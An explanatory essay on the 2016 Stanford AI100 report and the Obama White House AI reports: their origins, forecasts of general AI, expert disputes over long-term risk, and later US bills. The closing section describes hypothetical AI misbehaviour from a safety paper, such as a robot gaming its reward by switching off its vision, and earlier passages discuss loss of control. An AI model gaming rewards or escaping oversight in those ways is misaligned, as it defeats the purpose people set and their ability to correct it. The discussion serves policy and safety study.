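# The First AI100 Report and the Obama White House AI Reports of Autumn 2016

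## How the Stanford and White House reports came to be written

In the autumn of 2016, within six weeks of each other, Stanford University and the Obama White House published three documents on artificial intelligence (AI) and how the United States should prepare for it. The Stanford report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), came out before the other two. It was the first from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which convenes a panel of experts about every five years to assess the field. In October, the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of policy questions with 23 recommendations. It is called the OSTP report here because the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president,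 led the work. The NSTC published a companion at the same time, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), or R&D plan, on the research the federal government should fund.

Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as translation, image recognition or playing the board game Go. All AI in commercial use in 2016 was narrow. General AI, also called AGI, is a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed human intelligence. Some people have imagined it arising when a sufficiently intelligent system designs a more intelligent one, which then designs another. Long-term risk is the risk that people lose control of general AI or superintelligence, resulting in harm as severe as human extinction.

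By 2016 newspapers were covering the idea that people might be unable to control a machine much cleverer than themselves. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and well-known figures in industry, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates, had voiced similar worries in public. The OSTP report says that "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had drawn attention to these fears.

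### From Asilomar to the Stanford panel

AI100 grew out of a project that began before that alarm. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AI researchers, with some scholars of cognitive science, philosophy and law, worked in subgroups and then met for three days at Asilomar in California. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018), by the two people who ran the first AI100 study, gives the fullest account of what followed. Grosz and Stone write that Horvitz had mainly wanted a conversation within the field. He asked about AI's successes, the social, legal and ethical problems they raised, and what researchers could do early to improve the outcome. The short report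 from Asilomar drew far more interest than an internal exercise normally would, so Horvitz designed a much longer project, with a new panel about every five years for at least a hundred years.

Eric and Mary Horvitz endowed AI100 at Stanford, and it launched in December 2014. A standing committee decides what each study should cover and recruits the panel that writes the report. According to the Stanford News article *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*, the committee first met in 2015 under Barbara Grosz, a Harvard computer scientist. Eric Horvitz was also a member.

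The organisers had expected to spend several years on preparation, but they dropped that plan within a few months because AI was entering daily life and attracting public scrutiny faster than they had assumed. The committee agreed on the panel's assignment in the summer of 2015, recruited Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin as chair, and had the 17-member panel at work by mid-autumn.

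Thirteen of the panel's 17 members came from universities. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X. Three members worked outside the United States, in Israel, India and Canada. A few came from other disciplines, such as the law professor Ryan Calo and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, but most were AI researchers, and none was known mainly for work on long-term risk. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel "less geographically and field diverse than ideal", and add that some readers pointed this out. Because most members came from one field, the panel's judgements are good evidence of what that field believed, but weaker evidence on questions of politics, economics or catastrophe, where the field has no special expertise.

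The committee's charge to the panel narrowed the study further, to life in a typical North American city in 2030. The committee had also considered a survey of AI's subfields, or a close study of one technology, such as machine learning, or one area of use, such as healthcare. In cities, many AI applications would affect the same people. AI100 says it kept to one continent because the world's cities vary and a first study had limits. The panel had to identify likely advances over 15 years and their effects on daily life, work out what science, engineering, law and policy those advances would need, and consider how to steer the results towards the social good.

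Within that frame the panel picked eight domains:

- transportation
- home and service robots
- healthcare
- education
- low-resource communities
- public safety and security
- employment and the workplace
- entertainment

The Stanford report left out military uses. The committee attributed this to the report's focus on city life and insisted that it did not mean to play down AI in warfare.

All this left little room for general AI. Officials wrote in the R&D plan that most AI researchers thought it was still decades away. If they were right, it was unlikely to arrive in the period covered by a study of urban life up to 2030. AI100 did not forbid the subject in its charge, and even told the panel to expect surprises, including "unanticipated new AI competencies". But the panel concluded that AI was no imminent threat to humankind in a study that was limited to 15 years from the start.

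Panel members brainstormed in online meetings, drafted sections in one full-day session at the AAAI conference in February 2016, and revised them over the spring. They chose the main messages, which appear in the report's margins, at a last meeting in July during another large AI conference. Grosz and Stone date this meeting to 2017, evidently a mistake for 2016. Stanford released the report, about 28,000 words long, on 1 September 2016.

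### The White House process

The White House began later than Stanford but moved faster. On 3 May 2016 it announced a programme of public events on AI and a new NSTC Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, chaired the subcommittee with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Twenty departments and agencies sent representatives, including the CIA and the National Security Agency. According to a presentation to the HPC User Forum, a high-performance computing group, the subcommittee's charter was dated 6 May 2016 and set to expire on 31 July 2017, about six months into the next president's term. The subcommittee's duties included advising the White House on federal work in AI, coordinating the government's use of AI, and producing a plan for unclassified research.

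OSTP then took the subject around the country. The OSTP report contains a list of five public workshops:

| Date (2016) | Place | Subject | Co-hosts with OSTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Seattle | AI, law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| 7 June | Washington, DC | AI for social good | AAAI, Computing Community Consortium |
| 23 June | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
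| 28 June | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| 7 July | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The R&D plan counts four workshops. Most likely, these are the ones OSTP had announced in May, and the Palo Alto session, held as part of the Global Entrepreneurship Summit, joined the series later. More than 2,000 people attended the workshops in person, and over 3,500 watched the Washington workshop online. The co-hosts also ran separate meetings alongside each workshop, which government staff attended too.

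In June OSTP published a request for information, inviting anyone to comment on the workshops' subjects. It closed on 22 July with 161 responses. OSTP posted them on 6 September, five days after the Stanford report came out.

Work on the R&D plan ran in parallel. On 15 June the new subcommittee assigned the plan to the government's standing body for computing research, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) subcommittee, which set up a task force. Lynne Parker, who ran the National Science Foundation's division for intelligent systems, led the task force with Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The other members came from bodies such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The task force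 had just under four months to write the plan, and drew on the workshops, the public comments, published work and data requested from every agency that funded computing research.

The OSTP report's covering letter is dated 12 October 2016 and the R&D plan's is dated 13 October, though a NITRD newsletter gives 12 October as the plan's release date. Officials timed both releases to the White House Frontiers Conference. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), which represents computing researchers and had co-hosted the Washington workshop, observed that the plan got less press than the OSTP report.

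The two documents had different jobs. In the OSTP report the subcommittee surveyed the state of AI and its uses, then went through regulation, the workforce, fairness, safety, international relations and weapons, and made recommendations to federal agencies, industry and universities. It left most of the economics to a further report on automation and jobs. The task force had a narrower brief, to decide which research deserved federal money because companies were unlikely to fund it. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The R&D plan has seven strategies for such spending:

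1. long-term research
2. collaboration between people and AI
3. ethical, legal and social implications
4. safety and security
5. shared datasets
6. standards and benchmarks
7. the supply of researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan states that it is not intended to set policy on the use of AI, and it leaves each agency to draw up its own research agenda. The administration's position on whether to worry about superintelligence is therefore in the OSTP report, while the plan covers the research the administration thought worth funding.

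### How far the Stanford report shaped the other two

Grosz and Stone claim as one of their successes that their report helped to shape both the OSTP workshops and the documents that came out of them. Both had an interest in the claim, since Grosz chaired the standing committee and Stone chaired the panel. The dates count against the report having shaped the workshops. The last workshop took place on 7 July, the panel was still choosing its main messages that month, and the report was not published until September.

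The October documents are another matter, because their authors were still working after the Stanford report appeared. Three literature and patent searches in the R&D plan date from 30 August, and one of its footnotes records a web page that the task force consulted on 5 October. There was time to read the Stanford report and use it. The citations show what use officials made of it:

| Document | Where | What the citation supports |
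|---|---|---|
| OSTP report | Note 5, page 6 | A pointer to the Stanford appendix for a fuller history of AI |
| OSTP report | Note 48, page 23 | AI100's plan for periodic studies, in a list of projects that try to forecast AI |
| OSTP report | Note 49, page 23 | The fact that the first study came out in September 2016 |
| R&D plan | Note 16, page 8 | The claim that AI could improve wellbeing in nearly all sectors of society |
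| R&D plan | Note 16, page 10 (three times) | Automated tutoring that follows a student's progress, tutors that complement teachers, and lifelong learning |
| R&D plan | Note 16, page 15 (twice) | The expectation that many AI systems will work alongside people, and the difficulty of making them intuitive and helpful |
| R&D plan | Note 16, page 18 | The need for AI systems that perceive people better |

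The White House reports cite the AI100 report ten times, not counting an entry in the OSTP report's list of references. Three of the citations concern history or the existence of AI100 itself. The other seven repeat a single footnote in support of fairly general statements about what AI might do for people. None supports a claim about when general AI will arrive or how dangerous it might be. On those subjects officials cited other work or nobody, so agreement between Stanford and the White House about long-term risk is not evidence that one took its view from the other.

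Grosz and Stone could reply that a report can be influential without being cited. The Stanford panel recommended that government build up its own technical expertise in AI, and six weeks later the OSTP report recommended that agencies bring in such expertise at senior level when they regulate products that use AI. The recommendations are similar, but the advice is fairly obvious, and many workshop speakers or respondents to the request for information could have offered it.

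There is a better case for influence through the people involved in the Stanford report, who could contribute to the White House's work before the report came out in September. Calo's university co-hosted the Seattle workshop, Stanford co-hosted the one in Palo Alto, and AAAI, Horvitz's old society, co-hosted the one in Washington. The task force cited an article on AI and the law that Etzioni had co-written, and another on public concern about AI by Horvitz and a colleague. It also gave a box in the R&D plan to research on "security games", which uses game theory to schedule patrols at airports and ports, citing a book by the panel member Milind Tambe.

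It is harder to tell from the October documents whether panel members spoke at the workshops. The OSTP report names few speakers, none of whom sat on the Stanford panel. It mentions unnamed speakers in Washington who described using AI to plan anti-poaching patrols. The task force's box on Tambe's field describes protecting endangered wildlife as one use of security games, so Tambe, or someone close to that research, was likely present. If the Stanford study did help to shape the workshops, it was probably through researchers who were drafting one report while they talked to the people writing the others.

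## The Stanford panel's view that AI was no imminent threat, and the dispute over timing

The Stanford panel dealt with long-term risk in a few sentences near the front of its report. It "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", and expected increasingly useful applications between 2016 and 2030. It added that, unlike in films, no "race of superhuman robots" was on the horizon "or probably even possible".

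The panel saw no imminent threat partly because nobody had built a machine with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent", and it thought nobody was likely to in the near future. Without lasting goals, a program has no reason to resist the people who run it. Panel member Oren Etzioni had already made a similar argument, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). He said the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program, for example, can beat every living player but has no autonomy, since it does nothing until somebody starts a game.

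The panel also argued that each AI application required years of specialised research and careful, separate construction, so a better translation program did not bring a self-driving car any closer. This was a fair description of AI in 2016, when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol but could play no other game. The panel expected techniques to advance gradually, without "sudden, unexpected jumps", which would give people time to adapt. It acknowledged that small improvements in technique, computing power or data occasionally lead to "game-changing applications".

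All of this describes the machines of 2016. It is good evidence that general AI was not about to appear, but it does not show that superhuman machines are impossible, and the panel gave no other argument for that remark. The point about goals is also weaker than it looks, because people can give a machine goals. In 2015 Eric Horvitz and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich warned in Communications of the ACM that an autonomous system with access to large weapons or financial markets, but without careful human oversight, "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks".

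### Fear of AI, and the harms the panel took seriously

The panel seems to have worried more about public fear than about superintelligence. It argued that if society approached AI "primarily with fear and suspicion", the resulting mistakes would slow AI's development or drive it underground, and delay work on making it safe and reliable. This is the strongest part of its case, because someone who cares only about safety has reason to accept it. The panel also expected "scare-mongering" to increase pressure for tougher regulation, which could stifle useful technology or push it abroad.

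The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be "misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one field to another. It wanted each industry to have its own rules, as when the Food and Drug Administration oversees software in medical devices. This approach suits narrow AI, but general AI would belong to no single industry, so a government that followed the advice would have no regulator responsible for considering it. One panel member, Ryan Calo, had argued in 2014 for a federal robotics commission, but the panel cited his paper only on regulators' need for more expertise.

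The panel's chapter on policy gave no example of fear setting AI back. Its main evidence on regulation was a study of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries, co-written by Deirdre Mulligan, a member of AI100's standing committee. The study found that strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines, while the United States and Germany got better results from vaguer goals backed by "tough transparency requirements and meaningful enforcement". These findings are useful for writing rules, but they provide very little evidence on whether worry about AI leads to bad regulation.

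The panel gave much more space to harms that were already visible. Some speech recognition worked badly for women and for people with accents. An algorithm that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend can infer race from a postal code even if race is not in its data, although the panel thought that well-designed systems might be less biased than a typical person. The panel also worried that surveillance in cities and machines that seem human could threaten privacy. In one experiment, people were more likely to tell a computer when they were born if it first told them when it was built. The panel expected AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, with an unclear net effect. It wanted a public debate about how to share the wealth that a few large companies were accumulating.

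The AI100 report recommended more AI expertise in government, more money for research on AI's social effects, and fewer obstacles to that research. One obstacle was that American computer fraud and copyright laws left it unclear whether an academic or journalist could legally take apart a company's AI system to test it.

### What Horvitz had asked in 2014

The founding memo for AI100 was much broader than the panel's charge. Horvitz (2014), in *Reflections and Framing*, listed 18 topics for study, one of them "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz asked whether such outcomes were possible, whether they might come about by slow refinement or a fast "intelligence explosion", what people could do in advance to make them less likely, and what research would help. Horvitz thought studies would be worthwhile because they could either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or guide efforts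 to prevent them. A separate topic, on safety, included systems that recognise when they don't know enough to act and ask a person for help.

In the memo, Horvitz predicts that delays in putting useful AI to work will probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people have raised, and he asks whether anxiety about control might slow or shut down important research. In ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, he says of losing control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." But Horvitz and Dietterich still wanted computer scientists to keep investigating the possibility, even though they judged the risk to be low.

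The panel turned Horvitz's question about anxiety into a firm prediction. On loss of control, it addressed only whether the danger was imminent, not how it might arise or be prevented. Its narrow charge partly explains this, but the Asilomar panel of 2008–09 had said more. Horvitz's slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), list among that panel's findings "differences" over the rise of superintelligence and a need to study how to specify and control a system's behaviour. Someone who read only the Stanford report's verdict would not learn that AI researchers disagreed about this.

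### When the White House expected general AI

The White House gave a more exact timescale than "near future". John Holdren, OSTP's director, and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, wrote in the OSTP report's covering letter that it was "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence in the next 20 years, or before late 2036. In the report itself, the National Science and Technology Council's technology committee endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. A footnote gave a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away.

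Officials had reason for caution, because decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow AI had made little progress and researchers had told them there was no clear path to it. Predictions about AI had also often been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took 40 years. Officials cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI no more than 20 years away.

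The same report also contains evidence for the opposite view. It says that progress since about 2010 had surprised AI experts. On one popular image-recognition test, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of 5%. The report also cites a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin-flips. If that is right, the report's own 20-year forecast deserves little confidence too.

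Then there is the survey they cited. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups when they expected a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The poll ran in 2012 and 2013, and 170 people answered. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the median year by which each group put the chance at 10%, 50% and 90%:

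| Group | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on general AI | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| All | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Officials summarised the survey by saying that half of the respondents thought general AI at least 50% likely by 2040. That is consistent with "at least decades", since 2040 was 24 years away, but not with "very unlikely" in 20 years, because a straight line between the overall medians, 10% by 2022 and 50% by 2040, gives roughly a 40% chance by 2036.

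The officials may have had good reason to discount the survey. Its sample was odd. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on general AI and only 29 came from the list of most-cited researchers. But those 29 gave the same medians as the whole sample, so removing the enthusiasts would not have closed the gap with the officials' estimate. The difference in definitions matters more. The survey asked about AI that could do most jobs as well as a typical person, which is an easier test than the OSTP report's standard of matching people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Officials did warn that the survey's predictions were "highly uncertain", but they never explained why their own estimate was so much lower.

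Later surveys gave the panel's view more support. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2058, and a new group in 2019 gave even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. People who took part in both surveys moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply from Dafoe and Russell

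Etzioni did not trust the Müller and Bostrom survey and ran another. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. It had one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results:

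| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September, less than three weeks after the Stanford report came out. He argued that 25 years was "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and that few experts therefore believed AI was a threat to humanity.

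Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", and his answer was treated as a sign that he was unworried. Even Bostrom thought the earlier survey's medians gave too little weight to late dates. Etzioni's figures were also consistent with that survey, in which more than half of the respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50% chance of merely human-level AI. Dafoe and Russell noted that Etzioni's figures could also have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That is hard to reconcile with the Stanford panel's view that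 a race of robots was "probably" impossible, though a race of robots is not quite the same as superintelligence.

Their main point was that a distant threat can still be a concern. Most people who worry about climate change expect its worst effects decades from now, but they don't treat the delay as a reason to ignore them. The urgency depends on how the time left compares with the time needed to prepare. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), two advocates of safety research say they expect human-level AI later than AI scientists tend to. They still want research to begin early because they think it will need several decades. If they are right, a machine 30 years away is already a reason to start. A critic who thinks the machines are distant would still have to argue that the work will take less time than that, or that it is useless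 until they are closer.

Dafoe and Russell also rejected the idea that a machine would need to develop malice or a will of its own to be dangerous. In their view, the risk comes from giving an objective to a system more intelligent than the people who chose the objective, when its behaviour is hard to predict and the results may be irreversible. This directly answered the Stanford panel's point about machines with goals of their own.

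They were less careful with the survey evidence, writing that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most-cited AI researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Those researchers were only one of the four groups surveyed, and 29 of the 100 replied. The evidence that leading experts were worried was stronger than Etzioni allowed, but still weak.

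Etzioni responded on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and on their remaining differences wrote only that "time will tell". A later article by Etzioni, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, proposed watching for signs that general AI was close, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

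### The record since 2016

AI100's second panel reported in 2021. Its members included Julie Shah from the first panel and Terah Lyons, who had been executive secretary of the White House subcommittee. In *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) compare the two reports. They write that many of the social and ethical harms were no longer hypothetical, and that the first panel had tended to balance them with abstract hopes of a better outcome. The first panel had therefore picked the right near-term problems but treated them too gently. The summary of the annotations does not mention long-term risk.

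The 2021 panel still classed every leading AI application as narrow, but AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* described a change in how researchers built them. Transformers, a design for neural networks, could learn from huge amounts of text without human labels, and the same design worked for images and protein structures. With little or no retraining, one such model could match the best specialised systems on difficult tasks. The panel called these "early steps" and thought AI might never gain common sense without closer ties to the physical world.

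Five years later, the 2016 claim that each application takes years to build separately no longer holds. Developers now train a single general-purpose model, and other people find uses for it. The same model can translate a letter, write a program and describe a photograph.

The models also work much more independently. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR estimated that the best models of March 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. METR found that this task length had been doubling about every seven months, and it has kept rising since. These are largely software tasks with goals that people set, so the results don't refute the panel's statement about self-sustaining goals, but they make Etzioni's separation of intelligence from autonomy much less reassuring.

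Published forecasts of general AI still differ widely. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI overtakes the best human experts at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. The researchers newly surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* predicted a 50% chance of general AI only by 2060, but they answered in 2019, before general-purpose models were widely used.

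The White House's 20-year forecast runs to 2036. If events follow the scenario, Holdren and Smith will have been wrong by most of a decade. Going by the survey, they could still be right about the date, but even odds of arrival by 2060 do not make arrival before 2036 "very unlikely".

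## The White House view that fear of superintelligence should barely change policy

The White House agreed with the Stanford panel that general AI was a long way off, but it also had another reason for not acting on fears of superintelligence. Officials argued that, for the decisions in front of them, it hardly mattered whether the fears were right. The National Science and Technology Council's technology committee made the case in less than a page of the OSTP report:

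1. Some people predict an intelligence explosion. A footnote calls this "far from certain" and suggests that machine intelligence might instead keep rising gradually, even after passing the human level.
2. In the worst case, machines that people could no longer understand or control would be running critical systems. Many researchers expected something better: intelligent assistants and teammates that work safely.
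3. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
4. The best way to prepare for the speculative risks is to tackle the security, privacy and safety problems AI already causes, and to pay for research into longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.
5. Harmful superintelligence deserves some attention, but it "should not be the main driver of public policy for AI".

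The conclusion depends on the claim that both views lead to the same policies. If they do, the government can act without first deciding whether Bostrom or Etzioni is right.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, liked this approach. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) wrote that the officials had "wisely" ignored the Singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. Bundy repeated their claim about identical policies without asking which policies they meant, but complained that they said nothing about helping the public tell narrow AI from general AI. Bundy argued that people naturally assume a program that plays world-class Go could at least cope with driving a car, because every intelligent thing they knew before AI was an animal with some general intelligence. This is a good point about public debate but a little unfair to the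 OSTP report, which defines both terms and warns against this mistake in a footnote, though it doesn't propose any way of teaching the public the difference.

### Policies that both views support, and policies that only one does

Much of what the officials wanted fits their claim. Research into reliable AI, monitoring of the field and technical experts in government all make sense whether someone is worried about self-driving cars or extinction. But people with these different worries would disagree about how much to spend, and the committee did not discuss amounts.

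They might also have disagreed in 2016 about research on AI itself. Officials wanted more money for it, partly because it would lead to "faster progress on AI". They quoted the White House economist Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it. The R&D plan called for research towards general AI. Someone convinced that general AI could wipe out humanity might still fund this work, but would want safety research to come first or at least keep pace. The officials asked for both kinds of research without making either depend on the other.

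*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress in late 2026 that would regulate the most advanced AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate these models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A separate proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence.

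| Measure | Proposal | Reason to want it without believing in long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits and incident reports | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | To find faults in products people already use |
| Power to block dangerous models | All three bills | To keep tools for crime off the market |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | The same, but at a higher cost in delay |
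| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | SAFE AI Act draft | Perhaps to protect jobs |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders's bill | Hardly any |

The case for requiring approval before release depends only partly on fear of superintelligence. Regulators already approve medicines before sale, and a government worried only about hackers could want the same for AI. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But the delay is much easier to justify if the harm from one bad release might be irreversible. The case for limits on capability depends more clearly on the fear, because someone who sees no danger in a more intelligent machine has little reason to slow its arrival. Only a government that shared the fear would consider such limits, so by 2026 accepting the fear and dismissing it no longer led to "almost exactly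 the same policies".

None of these proposals is law. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Sanders's ban, Kennedy's bill, or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley to advance.

The committee can fairly say that it was only talking about the near and medium term. It never defined that period, but the bills came ten years later. In 2016 there were no advanced general-purpose models for an approval law to cover, and no regulator would have known how to test one. A limit on capabilities would have been even harder to write when the most impressive AI system could only play Go.

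This is mostly right about 2016, but legal powers take time to build. Congress would still have to pass the SAFE AI Act, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. Someone who took the risk seriously in 2016 might not have wanted a licensing system immediately, but would have wanted lawyers and engineers to start designing one.

Under this defence, the policies are the same only while general AI is distant, so the government has to notice when that changes and the argument no longer holds.

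### Watching for general AI

Officials did have a plan for noticing. At the workshops and related meetings they asked researchers how the government could recognise that general AI might be approaching, and they got three kinds of answer:

- One system can handle a wider range of less structured tasks. The example was a robot that does all the routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- One method works for applications that used to need several different methods.
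- Researchers solve a particular technical problem. The most common suggestion was transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to pick up another. A model trained to translate English into Spanish might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write poetry in Russian.

These were sensible things to look for. The housecleaning robot is taking longer, but the general-purpose language models of the early 2020s met the other two descriptions fairly well, including the part about Russian poetry.

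Three recommendations dealt with monitoring. In recommendation 10, officials asked the new subcommittee on machine learning and AI to watch for milestones, update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior leaders, but only to "consider" reporting to the public. Recommendation 11 was to watch progress in other countries, and recommendation 12 was for companies to keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon. Officials also suggested surveying experts often enough to see opinions change and running prediction markets, in which people profit from accurate forecasts.

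The weakest part was the reliance on companies. Officials noted that commercial labs still published their findings regularly, but warned that competition could make the labs more secretive and monitoring harder. Recommendation 12 nevertheless depended on those labs volunteering the information. Officials also attached no action to any milestone, so a subcommittee that spotted one would have had to tell senior leaders without an agreed plan for how to respond.

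It is hard to tell how much monitoring, if any, the subcommittee did. It outlasted its original charter and two changes of president. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) still lists its members' duties in almost the same words as the OSTP report, including watching "for the arrival of important technology milestones". The description does not name a milestone or mention a report on one. Elsewhere, the update describes large models such as GPT-4 as "a development toward scalable general-purpose AI", with skills that "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains". That is close to what the 2016 researchers had told the government to look for, but officials did not connect it to the old list.

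The later bills would replace goodwill with legal duties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the original FRONTIER Act would make large developers assess catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. A government that had worried about secrecy in 2016 could have asked for some of these measures then, even if it thought superintelligence was a fantasy.

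Bill Hibbard, who had called for democratic control of AI in a 2002 book, thought officials had been much too timid about openness. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) objected to the report's line that "many" people compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. Hibbard thought AI should instead be compared to the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. Because the mind has a physical basis, Hibbard argued, technology would eventually produce better minds. Rich people would buy more intelligence and use it to become richer, until ordinary humans could not follow the most important policy discussions. Hibbard suspected that officials knew all this and played it down to avoid alarming the public.

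Hibbard therefore wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and inner workings of every advanced AI system. The officials had asked for transparency mainly where federal grants paid for state and local systems that make important decisions about people. Hibbard expected critics to object that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that secrecy also protects wrongdoing, as when Volkswagen used secret software to cheat on emissions tests, and that the government could look for dangerous AI as it looks for nuclear weapons.

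The best answer to Hibbard is that a physical basis for the mind shows only that superhuman machines are possible, which the committee had not denied, and not when they will arrive. Publishing how every advanced system works would also be hard to undo if it proved a mistake, and software is much easier to copy and hide than a nuclear weapon. A regulator could inspect the systems without publishing everything. Still, Hibbard had found in the report a policy that depends on how much AI will matter, although the committee thought policy barely depended on that.

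### Obama's version

President Obama expressed a view similar to the committee's in a conversation with Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, which Wired magazine published in October 2016. He had told the national security team not to worry as much yet about machines taking over the world, and to worry more about hostile people breaking into computer systems. One of his examples was a narrow AI that could also cause a catastrophe, a specialised program whose only job was to get hold of nuclear codes and launch missiles.

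Ito thought general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, and that people could track progress by watching for them. Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. Both ideas have the same weakness, since they depend on somebody seeing the danger in time and being able to shut the system down.

### Cleaning robots and safety engineering

The OSTP report's discussion of safety is better than its page on superintelligence might suggest. Officials quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop and now runs the AI company Anthropic. The paper describes five problems using a cleaning robot:

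| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't keep asking people what they have lost |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from a factory floor that are dangerous in an office |

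These five problems are the best evidence for the committee's claim about identical policies, because a company that sells robots needs to solve them and so does anybody who fears superintelligence. But officials summed them up as a question of how to give machines common sense, which doesn't fit all five. A robot that switches off its vision because that is an easier way to earn its reward may understand that the room is dirty. A more intelligent robot would probably be better at finding such tricks.

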